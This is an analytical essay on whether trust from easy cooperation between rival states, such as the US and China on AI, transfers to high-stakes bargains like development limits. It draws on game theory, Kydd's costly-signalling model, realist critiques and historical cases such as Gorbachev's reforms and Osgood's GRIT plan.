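# Whether trust built on low-stakes cooperation transfers to high-stakes security bargains

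## What it means for trust to transfer

Governments that distrust each other often start by cooperating where neither has much to lose. They agree on technical definitions, open a hotline or let their scientists meet. Diplomats and researchers commonly recommend this order because they think easy agreements build the trust needed for hard ones, such as limits on weapons. If two rivals have both kept an easy agreement, should either expect the other to keep one that would hurt if the other broke it?

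The question has become a practical one for artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had compared 44 government and company documents to find topics on which the two countries' positions already overlapped. It notes that Washington and Moscow worked together during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations, and that such cooperation typically begins with sustained dialogue. This precedent shows that rivals can cooperate on safety, but not whether doing so made either superpower readier to accept limits on its arsenal.

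### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each looks after its own safety. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the resulting security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, whether or not it means them harm. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. The Germans regarded their colonies and trade as hostages that Britain could seize in any quarrel.

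Two states that would both be content with the status quo can therefore end up in an arms race. Wheeler (2007), a scholar of trust between states, pointed out that a state can err by distrusting a rival that is only defending itself, which brings on needless competition, or by trusting a rival that means to take advantage, in which case it may suffer severe harm.

### Coordination, collaboration and the stag hunt

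The more each side could gain by breaking an agreement, the more trust the agreement needs. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) distinguishes two kinds of problem on this basis.

In a coordination problem, both sides gain by matching each other's choice, and neither gains by cheating once they match. Suppose two governments want to exchange reports of AI accidents and must first agree on what counts as an accident. State A prefers definition X and state B prefers definition Y, but a report that uses one definition is useless to a government that uses the other. The numbers below are illustrative. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

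| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both use X, B gets 1. It would prefer that both use Y, but if it switches alone, it gets 0. Stein calls such an agreement self-enforcing in the strict sense that a state that breaks it loses at once, even if no one punishes it. The two governments may bargain hard over whether to use X or Y, but once they have settled, neither has much reason to watch the other.

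In a collaboration problem, each side gains by cheating while the other cooperates. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020). Cooperating might mean keeping to an arms limit, and defecting might mean secretly exceeding it.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
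| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 2 instead of 1 if B cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. Even if they reach mutual cooperation, each would still gain by defecting, which is why Stein holds that agreements of this kind need ways to detect cheating and secure compliance.

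Cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides expect to meet again indefinitely, because a breach today would forfeit later gains. Stein doubted that this helps states much. States can disappear, so they cannot count on an endless series of rounds, and the stakes (what a state loses if it cooperates and the other side does not) are typically so high that fear drives them to defect unless they have a formal agreement. His doubt applies to any plan to build trust by starting with minor matters. A state may cooperate on a minor matter for years because the steady benefits are worth more to it than any single breach, but still defect on a major one, where a single breach may be worth more than all the benefits of cooperating.

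Between these two problems lies the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau. If all the hunters hold their positions, they catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

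Cooperation holds once both sides expect it, as in a coordination problem, because if B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. But a state that cooperates alone suffers for it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is also stable, and two states that both prefer cooperation can get stuck there because each fears what the other will do. They lack assurance about each other's preferences, which Stein says arrangements such as extradition treaties can provide.

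The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ here only in whether a state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other state. In both games, a state gets −1 if it cooperates alone and 0 if nobody cooperates. In the stag hunt, it gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other state. In the prisoner's dilemma, these two payoffs are swapped. A state with the stag hunt's ranking is a trustworthy type, and one with the prisoner's dilemma's ranking is an untrustworthy type. A trustworthy state knows its own ranking but has to guess its rival's. If the rival is also trustworthy, they are in a stag hunt and both can do well. If the rival is untrustworthy, the only stable outcome is mutual defection.

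A development limit, meaning a binding restriction on how powerful an AI system a country may build or how fast it may build it, could fit either game. A government that thinks nobody could control AI beyond a certain level would rather both countries stop than continue alone, as in the stag hunt. A government that expects such a system to give it a lasting advantage would prefer to continue while its rival stops.

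The 1983 article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that scholars would learn more from better models of how states enforce agreements. The objection has some force, since real agreements mix coordination and collaboration problems. Two governments that test AI systems together face a coordination problem when they choose a method and a collaboration problem when they decide how much to disclose. The games are still useful for the narrower task of working out what a state would gain by breaking each clause of an agreement.

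### Trust as a belief about preferences

In security bargains, trust is how likely a state thinks it is that the other side would rather keep an agreement than exploit it. For a trustworthy state, this is the probability that the two are in a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. The definition follows the political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models how states can raise that probability through costly signals, which are acts that an untrustworthy state would not find worth imitating.

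Wheeler (2008) thinks this definition misses what trust is. He draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who distinguished predicting what someone will do from expecting them to do what is right. On Hollis's view, a purely self-interested actor plays fair only until it has a better reason not to, and that is a poor basis for trust. Rival governments seldom have grounds to expect moral loyalty from each other, so a belief about preferences is probably the most they can hope for. Hollis's warning still applies, because a preference for keeping a bargain may not survive a change in what the bargain is worth. It also may not survive a change of government, as Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to a policy.

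Because trust is a matter of probability, the same amount of it can be enough for one bargain and too little for another. The trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other side cooperating at which cooperation is worth the risk, rises with the stakes. Jervis writes that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to take the rabbit, even if he trusts his companions and prefers venison. States trust more easily when they can withstand being cheated. Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. People could agree completely about Soviet intentions and still take opposite sides.

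Trust in this sense is easy to confuse with confidence in the other side's competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that people who trust someone rely on that person to be both able and willing to do something. Only willingness has to do with preferences. A government might sincerely want to keep a development limit and fail because one of its companies evaded the rules. A rival can reasonably worry about this, but further proof of the government's good intentions will not reduce that worry.

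Trust also differs from liking. Two leaders can enjoy each other's company while each believes the other would cheat. The encyclopedia's entry notes that people arguably trust strangers without presuming any goodwill from them, and two hostile governments can each be fairly sure that the other dreads an accidental war as much as it does.

Inspection can even replace trust. According to the same entry, the more one party monitors and constrains another beyond a certain point, the less it trusts that party. An inspected agreement may work well between states that deeply distrust each other, so cooperation is weak evidence of trust. Keating and Ruzicka, in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, propose looking instead at hedging, the precautions a state takes in case the other side lets it down. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, examined hedging by Europe's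 microstates over several centuries and found that most hedge carefully, agreeing only to arrangements with protections such as opt-out clauses.

Trust also concerns particular actions. The encyclopedia's entry quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin's formula that A trusts B to do X. A government may trust its rival to report a dangerous accident but not to stop training a more powerful system. For trust to transfer, cooperation on one matter has to change belief or behaviour in a way that carries over to another.

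### What easy cooperation might change

People who recommend easy agreements as a first step tend to run three claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

The most ambitious claim, and one about trust itself, is that easy cooperation changes what each side believes about the other's intentions. Evidence for it would have to include estimates of the other side's preferences from before and after the cooperation, such as intelligence assessments or, in a laboratory, the odds players give that the other is trustworthy. Anyone making the claim would also have to explain how the cooperation could reveal intentions, since an untrustworthy side will also keep an agreement when doing so requires no sacrifice.

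Easy cooperation might also change habits and expectations. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Officials who have used a phone line every month may well use it in an emergency, even if their opinion of the people at the other end hasn't changed. Expectations can also change while beliefs about preferences stay the same. In a stag hunt, two states may each believe the other wants cooperation and still fail to cooperate, because each expects the other to back out of fear. A record of cooperation can settle that fear. Yoder and Haynes note this effect in their two-round game, where cooperation in the first round also helps players who already trust each other coordinate on cooperating in the second.

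Some scholars would count all this as trust. *From trust to trusting* (2025) sets out how one might understand trust as a practice, and in that sense a settled habit of consulting could already be a form of trust. Whatever one calls the habit, the evidence for it is whether officials keep notifying and answering each other when doing so becomes inconvenient, after the people who set up the arrangement have left, and on subjects the original agreement did not cover.

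The remaining claim is more modest and doesn't require either side's trust in the other to change. It is that easy cooperation leaves behind tools and contacts, such as shared definitions, secure lines, test methods and officials who know whom to call, which make a later deal easier to negotiate or check. According to Stein's summary, Keohane (1982) argued in *The demand for international regimes* that standing arrangements between states serve partly to improve the information available to them. Stein objected that Keohane took the states' desire for agreements as given. The objection applies here too, because a good test method is useful mainly to governments that already want a limit. The claim would be supported if negotiators of the later agreement used what the earlier one had left them, and if this saved them time or disputes.

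### A test for transfer

Transfer has happened only if a state accepts a risk in the hard matter that it would have refused without the easy cooperation.

The risk that counts is whatever remains after inspections, opt-out clauses and other hedges. Keating and Ruzicka think a calculated acceptance of vulnerability is not enough to identify trust, and taking the hedges into account partly answers their objection. If inspectors can see everything that a limit covers, a state may sign it with no more trust than it had before. Tools can have the same effect. If a shared test method from an earlier, easier project makes cheating on a development limit easy to catch, the method has reduced the risk, and a state that signs has not accepted any risk it would once have refused. The earlier project then helped, perhaps decisively, without any transfer of trust.

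The other half of the test, what the state would have done without the easy cooperation, is harder to establish. Governments that want better relations will sign both easy and hard agreements, often the easy ones first because those take less time. This sequence looks like transfer even if the easy agreements contributed nothing. An experimenter can address this problem by having only some participants play an easy game, then comparing how the two groups play a hard one. Historians of rival states cannot run that comparison. Their best evidence would be an offer that a government refused before the easy cooperation and accepted afterwards, with the same terms, the same leaders and a similar military balance, or an internal record in which officials give the earlier cooperation as their reason for agreeing.

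## How much a cooperative act reveals about intentions

A state that keeps an easy agreement may be trustworthy, or it may have had no good reason to break it. A rival has to judge how much more likely a trustworthy state was to keep the agreement than an untrustworthy state. Kydd published the standard model of this problem in 2000 and developed it in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. The model shows how one cooperative act can change a rival's mind, and why a very easy one should barely do so.

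### Kydd's two-round game

The model has two states, each of which knows whether it is trustworthy but not whether the other is. In the first of two rounds, both decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust in the other and chooses again in the second round. The payoffs follow the same pattern in both rounds, but one round can matter more than the other. For example, the first might be an exchange of observers at military exercises and the second a treaty on missiles.

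The second round is easier to analyse because nothing comes after it, so no state has to worry about what its choice will reveal. An untrustworthy state defects whatever it expects the other to do. A trustworthy state cooperates only if it thinks the other is likely enough to cooperate too. Let R be its payoff from mutual cooperation, T from exploiting the other, P from mutual defection and S from being exploited. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

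p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

or, after rearranging, when

p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. P − S is what the state loses by cooperating with a rival that defects, and R − T is what it gains by cooperating with a rival that cooperates. If R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If exploitation is more harmful and S falls to −2, the threshold rises to 0.75, and at S = −8 it is 0.9.

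The amount of trust a state needs to cooperate depends only on the ratio of possible loss to possible gain, so multiplying every payoff by ten would not change it. A high-stakes bargain therefore needs more trust than a minor one only when the harm from being cheated is larger relative to the gain, which is often true of arms limits.

Yoder and Haynes point out that mutual defection in both rounds remains possible at every level of trust. Kydd sets this possibility aside because he thinks it unrealistic that states with enough trust to cooperate would settle on an outcome they both like less.

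### How far one act should move a belief

Between the rounds, each state revises its trust by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the act = odds before × (share of trustworthy states that would do it ÷ share of untrustworthy states that would do it)

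Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is trustworthy at 0.3, so the odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The table compares an easy agreement, which nearly every state would keep, with a major concession that few untrustworthy states would make. The percentages are illustrative.

| | Easy agreement | Costly concession |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy states that would do it | 95% | 70% |
| Untrustworthy states that would do it | 90% | 10% |
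| First share divided by second | 1.06 | 7 |
| Belief if the rival does it | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Belief if the rival does not | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The easy agreement raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.45, or from a probability of about 0.30 to 0.31. The difficult concession raises them from 0.43 to 3, or a probability of 0.75. If the government's trust threshold is 0.5, it would cooperate in the second round after the concession but not after the easy agreement.

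Refusing or breaking the easy agreement changes the odds that a state is trustworthy much more than keeping it does. 5% of trustworthy states would fail to keep it, compared with 10% of untrustworthy ones, so a failure cuts those odds in half. A government can reasonably be alarmed when a rival refuses or breaks an easy agreement, even though it should take little comfort when the rival keeps one.

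Thirty percent of trustworthy states would not make the concession that requires a major sacrifice, and their rivals would then trust them even less than before.

### How large the first step has to be

In Kydd's model, the share of untrustworthy states that cooperate in the first round depends on what they would gain by it. The following example uses his structure with made-up numbers. Trustworthy states have the payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Untrustworthy states have R = 3 and T = 4, with the same P and S. Each state starts with a trust level of 0.3. The first round carries a share *a* of the total stakes, and the second carries the remaining 1 − *a*.

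If every trustworthy state cooperates in the first round, every untrustworthy one defects, and both sides know this, then cooperating proves that a state is trustworthy. Two states that have both cooperated will cooperate again, and any other pair will defect. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types behave differently and neither would gain by switching. Whether it holds depends on the size of *a*.

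An untrustworthy state could imitate a trustworthy one by cooperating in the first round and cheating in the second. Imitation costs it 1 in the first round whatever its rival does, since it gets 3 instead of 4 from a rival that cooperates and 0 instead of 1 from one that defects. Weighted by the size of the round, the cost is *a*. In return, it can exploit a rival that now trusts it, getting 4 instead of 1 in the second round. This works only if the rival is trustworthy, which has a probability of 0.3, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 3 × (1 − *a*), or 0.9(1 − *a*). The untrustworthy state declines to imitate if

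*a* ≥ 0.9(1 − *a*), which means *a* ≥ 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47.

A trustworthy state also takes a risk by cooperating first. It does better by 1 if its rival cooperates, getting 4 instead of 3, and worse by 1 if its rival defects. With a 0.3 chance of the first and a 0.7 chance of the second, the expected cost is 0.4*a*. If the rival turns out to be trustworthy, they cooperate in the second round and the state gets 4 instead of 1, so its expected gain is again 0.9(1 − *a*). It takes the risk if

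0.4*a* ≤ 0.9(1 − *a*), which means *a* ≤ 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69.

A first step therefore separates the types only if it accounts for between 47% and 69% of the total stakes. The next table shows the losses and gains for steps of three sizes, assuming the rival would take cooperation as proof.

| First step as a share of total stakes | Gain from being trusted (either type) | Cost to an untrustworthy state | Cost to a trustworthy state | Who takes the step |
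|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.008 | Both |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Only the trustworthy |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.32 | Neither |

At 2%, an untrustworthy state would give up 0.02 for an expected gain of 0.88. Any government that planned to cheat later would make that trade. Its rival can work this out, so the rival will not take the step as proof of trustworthiness.

Yoder and Haynes's model predicts that when initial trust is low and the first step is small, untrustworthy states sometimes imitate trustworthy ones by taking the step, and trustworthy states sometimes respond by cooperating. In the example, seeing a rival take the step would raise trust from 0.3 to the threshold of 0.5 only if no more than 43% of untrustworthy states took it. When trust starts above the threshold, both types take the small step. The trustworthy state then cooperates in the second round because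 of the trust it already had, and the untrustworthy one cheats it.

A first step worth about half the total is larger than what people usually mean by starting small. Kydd answers that more distrustful states need smaller steps. If each state in the example initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is trustworthy, the workable range for the first step falls to between 23% and 27% of the total. At 5%, the range is between 13% and 14%. A step of 2% would separate trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones only if that initial chance were about 0.7%.

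The range never disappears in this example, which fits Kydd's conclusion that trustworthy states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But it narrows quickly as mistrust grows. Governments that deeply distrust each other would have to measure the value of an opening concession to within a few per cent of everything at stake, and agree on the measurement, which no negotiator can do. In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes found that moderate first stakes did work best, but players cooperated much less than the model predicts.

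The exact percentages depend on the payoffs and on the game ending after two rounds. A series of steps could produce different results. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) shows that small opening gestures can overcome mistrust among many players as well as between two. But whatever the numbers, if trustworthy and untrustworthy states both benefit from being trusted, an act that requires almost no sacrifice from an untrustworthy state cannot show which kind of state took it.

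### Why trustworthy states must be readier to take risks

Both types of state in the example gain equally from being trusted. The first step distinguishes them because an untrustworthy state gives up 1 per unit of stakes by taking it, while a trustworthy one gives up only 0.4. The difference arises when the rival cooperates, because a trustworthy state then prefers to have cooperated too, while an untrustworthy one would rather have exploited the rival. More generally, Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation.

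*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) applies the same reasoning to generations of players who succeed one another and sometimes misread the other side. Again, well-meaning players reassure selectively only if costs fall in an intermediate range, and they do so after private signs of trouble. In the model, even a small chance that a private message will leak can lock the two sides into lasting peace or conflict.

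Kydd's argument assumes, as Yoder and Haynes note, that both types lose equally when a rival exploits them. If the trustworthy state loses more, his condition can fail. Suppose that state is smaller or has other enemies, so that being exploited leaves it with −2 instead of 0. Its expected loss from cooperating first rises from 0.4 to 1.8 per unit, and it will take the first step only if that step carries no more than a third of the stakes. An untrustworthy state whose payoffs have not changed will imitate any step that carries less than 47% of the stakes. That includes every step the trustworthy state is willing to take, so the first step cannot show which type a state is.

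Military gestures may often have this problem. Montgomery (2006) points out in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to show that it wants only security. He also asks when a state can avoid this. The answer depends largely on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and on the offence–defence balance, which is how much a state must spend on attack to offset its rival's spending on defence.

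Montgomery argues that when defence has the advantage, defensive weapons reveal little about a government's intentions, because aggressive states will buy them too. A peaceful state would have to make large concessions to stand out, even if defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. Scholars had usually expected reassurance to be easiest under these conditions, because a peaceful state could buy only defensive weapons and be both safe and visibly harmless.

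He concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policies. These conditions are hard to meet. Jervis's British fleet, for example, would fail the first because it was equally useful for defence and attack.

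Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares reassurance with threats and finds reassurance harder for several reasons, including changes in relative power. A rising state with hostile aims has an incentive to cooperate while it is weak, since its rivals might otherwise act to stop its rise. In the early 2000s, American observers found China's cooperation hard to interpret because even a hostile China would have had good reason to cooperate.

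Suppose an untrustworthy state in the example is gaining power and expects that exploiting its rival in the second round will be worth 9 instead of 4. It will then imitate any first step worth less than 71% of the stakes. Trustworthy states will still refuse any step worth more than 69%, so no workable first step remains. According to Yoder and Haynes, other models leave some room for reassurance even when power is shifting.

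Yoder notes that the most ambitious hostile states prefer to pursue their aims at once rather than imitate cooperative ones, even if this brings opposition or weakens them later. An early act of cooperation can therefore help rule out the most aggressive kind of rival, but it leaves open whether the state is trustworthy or merely patient.

### Signals that cost honest states less

Ideally, a signal would penalize only lying states. In the literature on threats, the usual example is a public commitment that voters will punish a leader for breaking. Scholars call this tying one's hands, and it carries no penalty for a leader who means to keep the commitment. By contrast, money spent on fortifications is a sunk cost, which honest and dishonest states both pay.

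Yoder argues that pure hand-tying is rarer in reassurance. Voters who dislike a rival are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to it, and a leader who commits the country to a peaceful ideology may also weaken the country's bargaining position with third parties. Most acts that scholars recommend for reassurance, such as cutting forces or forgoing easy expansion, also leave a peaceful state more exposed. Even an arms control agreement reveals little about intentions if it benefits both sides equally, since a hostile state would sign it for the gains. To be convincing, the agreement has to favour the state that needs reassuring.

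A state's refusal to support a rival's preferred institutions can be as hard to interpret as its cooperation, because a weaker state with no hostile aims may still leave the stronger one to maintain arrangements that benefit both. Yoder's example is late nineteenth-century Britain, which could not easily tell whether a rising, protectionist United States opposed a liberal world economy or was simply benefiting from one while leaving Britain to support it.

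It can also be hard to tell which issue an act concerns. A hostile state has reason to present its cooperative acts as evidence of its intentions on issues its rival cares about, and to blame its uncooperative acts on issues the rival cares little about.

Experiments on threats also suggest that small costs add little credibility. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) classified costs by whether a state incurs them now or later and whether they depend on what it does next. This added two types to the familiar sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs are ones a state is committed to incurring in future, and reducible costs are ones it incurs now but can recover by keeping its word. For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, but high-cost signals were much more credible. Only reducible costs added credibility even when they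 were low.

Quek studied whether people believed someone was resolved to carry out a threat, and people may judge a promise of restraint differently. Still, the jump fits Kydd's model, in which a first step below a certain size persuades nobody.

Even a leader's bare statement might be credible if other people would bear heavy costs by acting on it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* considers firms that have to make expensive changes to prepare for cooperation between two countries. A leader who plans to cheat may be unwilling to mislead these firms into wasting money, so a promise to cooperate can reveal the leader's true preferences. This depends on the leader caring about the firms' losses, and it works fully only if competition forces firms to adjust or the firms themselves want the cooperation.

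### Whether states can know each other's intentions

Offensive realists, a group of international relations theorists, doubt that any signal can make states confident about each other's intentions. They argue that such confidence is almost never possible, so states have to prepare for the worst. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, cite John Mearsheimer as the leading example. In his view, this uncertainty may prevent two states from cooperating even when both want only security.

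Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015) that states cannot know each other's intentions. Only a handful of people in any government know its plans for using force, and they have reasons to hide them. Outsiders must therefore rely on indirect evidence, all of which Rosato considers weak.

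In his view, a country's political system reveals little about its intentions. Scholars with full access to the archives still argue over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even a state that wants only security might seek it by destroying its rivals. He also denies that democracies are more peaceful than other states or that a shared ideology produces trust.

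A state's behaviour does not reliably reveal its intentions either. Great powers seldom make large arms cuts because these would leave them vulnerable, and delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Security institutions such as the League of Nations and the United Nations required so little of their members that joining proved nothing about a state's intentions. Intentions also change when new leaders take office, when existing ones reconsider, or when power and technology shift. Rosato concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China keeps rising.

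Rosato later extended the argument in a book about pairs of great powers that supposedly trusted each other. He argues that the two sides in each pair went on mistrusting each other and competing for advantage. The pairs include Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time, Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, and the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War.

*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015) replied to an earlier article in which Rosato made the same case. Charles Glaser, a leading defensive realist, accepts that states are uncertain about each other but denies that this alone makes cooperation hopeless. According to Yoder and Haynes, both he and Kydd have argued that a state unsure of its rival may risk less by trying to cooperate than by arming, because arming will provoke a rival that might have been harmless.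 In Kydd's model, a rational state also cannot ignore informative behaviour. If hostile states are less likely than others to make a certain concession, a state that sees its rival make it should consider the rival less likely to be hostile.

Much of this dispute is about how confident a state needs to be. The costly concession in the earlier table raised trust from 0.3 to 0.75, which leaves one chance in four that the rival is untrustworthy. Rosato could fairly call that uncertainty. That level of trust is still enough for a bargain with a threshold of 0.5, but not for one with a threshold of 0.9, such as a limit that would leave a cheated state open to attack. Rosato's evidence that great powers stayed suspicious of each other is therefore compatible with their having learned enough for some agreements.

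His point about changing intentions is harder to answer within Kydd's model, where a state's type stays the same from one round to the next. If intentions can change, evidence about them is less useful the longer a bargain has to last. If a government is 75% sure that its rival is trustworthy today, but expects a one-in-five chance that a trustworthy rival will turn untrustworthy before the agreement matures, it can be only 60% sure that the rival will be trustworthy by then.

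Acharya and Ramsay give offensive realists a more rigorous argument, in which cooperation fails even though each state is certain the other is trustworthy. Their two states are unsure whether military technology favours attack, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would make it a stag hunt. In the simplest version, one state observes the offence-defence balance exactly and the other observes it with a tiny error.

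A state that clearly sees an advantage for attack will defect. A state whose reading favours attack slightly less will also defect, because it knows that its rival may have seen a stronger advantage for attack and may be about to defect. The same reasoning applies to each reading that favours attack a little less, up to those that leave no doubt about the advantage of defence. In this version, the result requires a trust threshold above one half.

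Communication does not easily solve the two states' problem. Letting one of them send a message from a finite list before they choose changes nothing, and under some conditions neither does letting each send one of two messages. Yoder and Haynes object that such messages are cheap talk, so the result leaves Kydd's argument about costly signals intact. The model does show, as Kydd's does not, that two governments may know each other's preferences and still need to be sure that they see the military situation alike.

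### Domestic choices as signals

A state may be able to reveal its international intentions through domestic policy when every convincing foreign concession is too dangerous. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises a theory published in 2026 by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, who argue that domestic policies can do this without giving an untrustworthy rival an opening to exploit. The theory builds on work by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, who argued that leaders' choices at home also shape their reputations abroad.

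The theory adds one feature, independence, to a two-round game much like Kydd's. A step is more independent the less its payoff depends on what the rival does. Reforming censorship or farming is more independent than reducing arms, because the payoff depends mostly on whether the government wants the reform, while the payoff from an arms reduction depends heavily on whether the rival also disarms. The more independent a first step is, the less a trustworthy state has to fear from taking it, and the less trust it needs to begin. A hostile state also can no longer claim that it is holding back only because it fears being cheated.

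If both sides' choices are independent enough, trust can begin to grow even when each is almost certain that the other is hostile. No first step is then too large for a trustworthy state, so the upper limit of 69% in the earlier example disappears. A government can make a dramatic reform at once instead of searching for a foreign concession of exactly the right size. The theory is less useful when initial trust is very high, because hostile states still gain by hiding their intentions until the second round.

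Domestic policy can reveal a state's foreign intentions only if its domestic preferences are related to its foreign ones. A change in the speed limit, for example, has no bearing on whether a state will keep an arms treaty. The link can be fairly loose, but the rival has to know it exists.

The main historical case is the Soviet Union under Gorbachev. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration believed Moscow broke its arms agreements, and neither side wanted to risk a large concession. Gorbachev's government then released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and raised the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. It also loosened censorship and allowed some private enterprise.

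George Shultz, the American secretary of state, wrote that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union and later ambassador in Moscow, thought that the Soviet foreign minister's changing attitude to human rights did most to persuade Shultz that the two had compatible goals. These reforms began before December 1987, when the two countries signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Kydd had identified as the first important costly signal from Moscow.

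The sequence and the testimony support the theory because they connect particular reforms to changes in what American officials believed. They do not show how much the reforms achieved alone, because Gorbachev was making concessions on arms in the same years. The reforms were also difficult changes to how the Communist Party governed, which is why Western officials found them hard to dismiss as a trick.

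After Park Chung-hee and other officers seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that Park, who had past Communist ties, was a Communist agent. The United States disavowed the coup and waited. Park's government suppressed Communists and pushed through economic reforms without American support, and by October the American ambassador was reporting that the regime offered much hope. President Kennedy received Park at the White House later that year.

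The theory predicts this one-sided pattern when one state has safe domestic choices available and the other has only risky foreign ones. The South Koreans were already fairly confident of American support if they proved themselves anti-Communist, so they could risk moving first. Park's example also shows that a reassuring reform does not have to be liberal. But Park was a prospective client showing an ally which side he was on, whereas a rival has to show that it will accept limits on its own power. A crackdown on its domestic enemies does not necessarily show that.

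McManus and her coauthors suggest that domestic reforms might one day help the United States and China begin to build trust. Rosato would object that a country's domestic character is a poor guide to its plans. During the Cold War, the ideological contest gave American officials a reason to link Soviet repression to Soviet foreign policy, so a change in one suggested a change in the other. Without such a link, a rival can learn from a government's domestic reforms only what that government wants at home.

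## Starting with small stakes and raising them

Kydd's model has a single opening step, but most advice on building trust describes many steps, each a little larger than the last. Economists call this gradualism. Its supporters argue that it limits the damage if a partner cheats early, because little is at stake then. They also argue that it screens partners, because those that have not cheated after several steps are more likely to be trustworthy.

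The value of gradualism depends heavily on whether an untrustworthy rival would cheat while the stakes are still small. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its rival is trustworthy. With each agreement, the government gains an amount equal to the stakes if the rival keeps it and loses the same amount if the rival breaks it. Signing an agreement with stakes of 16 straight away has an expected value of 0.3 × 16 − 0.7 × 16, or −6.4. The government could instead start with stakes of 1 and go on to 16 only if the rival keeps the first agreement. If an untrustworthy rival would break the first agreement, this plan has an expected value of 0.3 × 17 − 0.7 × 1, or 4.4. If such a rival would keep the first agreement and break the second, the expected value is 1 − 6.4, or −5.4.

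### Osgood's plan for an arms race in reverse

The best-known plan of this kind for rival states came from the American psychologist Charles Osgood, in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoked equal threats from the other, and thought conciliatory acts could build on each other in the same way. He called the plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side starts alone with a small conciliatory move, announced in advance. If the other side responds in kind, the moves get larger, as Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains.

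Osgood advised governments making these moves to take more risk only as the rival reciprocates, and to vary the kind of move. *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) adds that the government should publicise each move widely, if possible in the rival's own country, and should not demand anything in return. Announcing a move in advance lets the rival compare the promise with what follows. A demand would turn the gesture into an offer, which the rival could dismiss as a bargaining trick.

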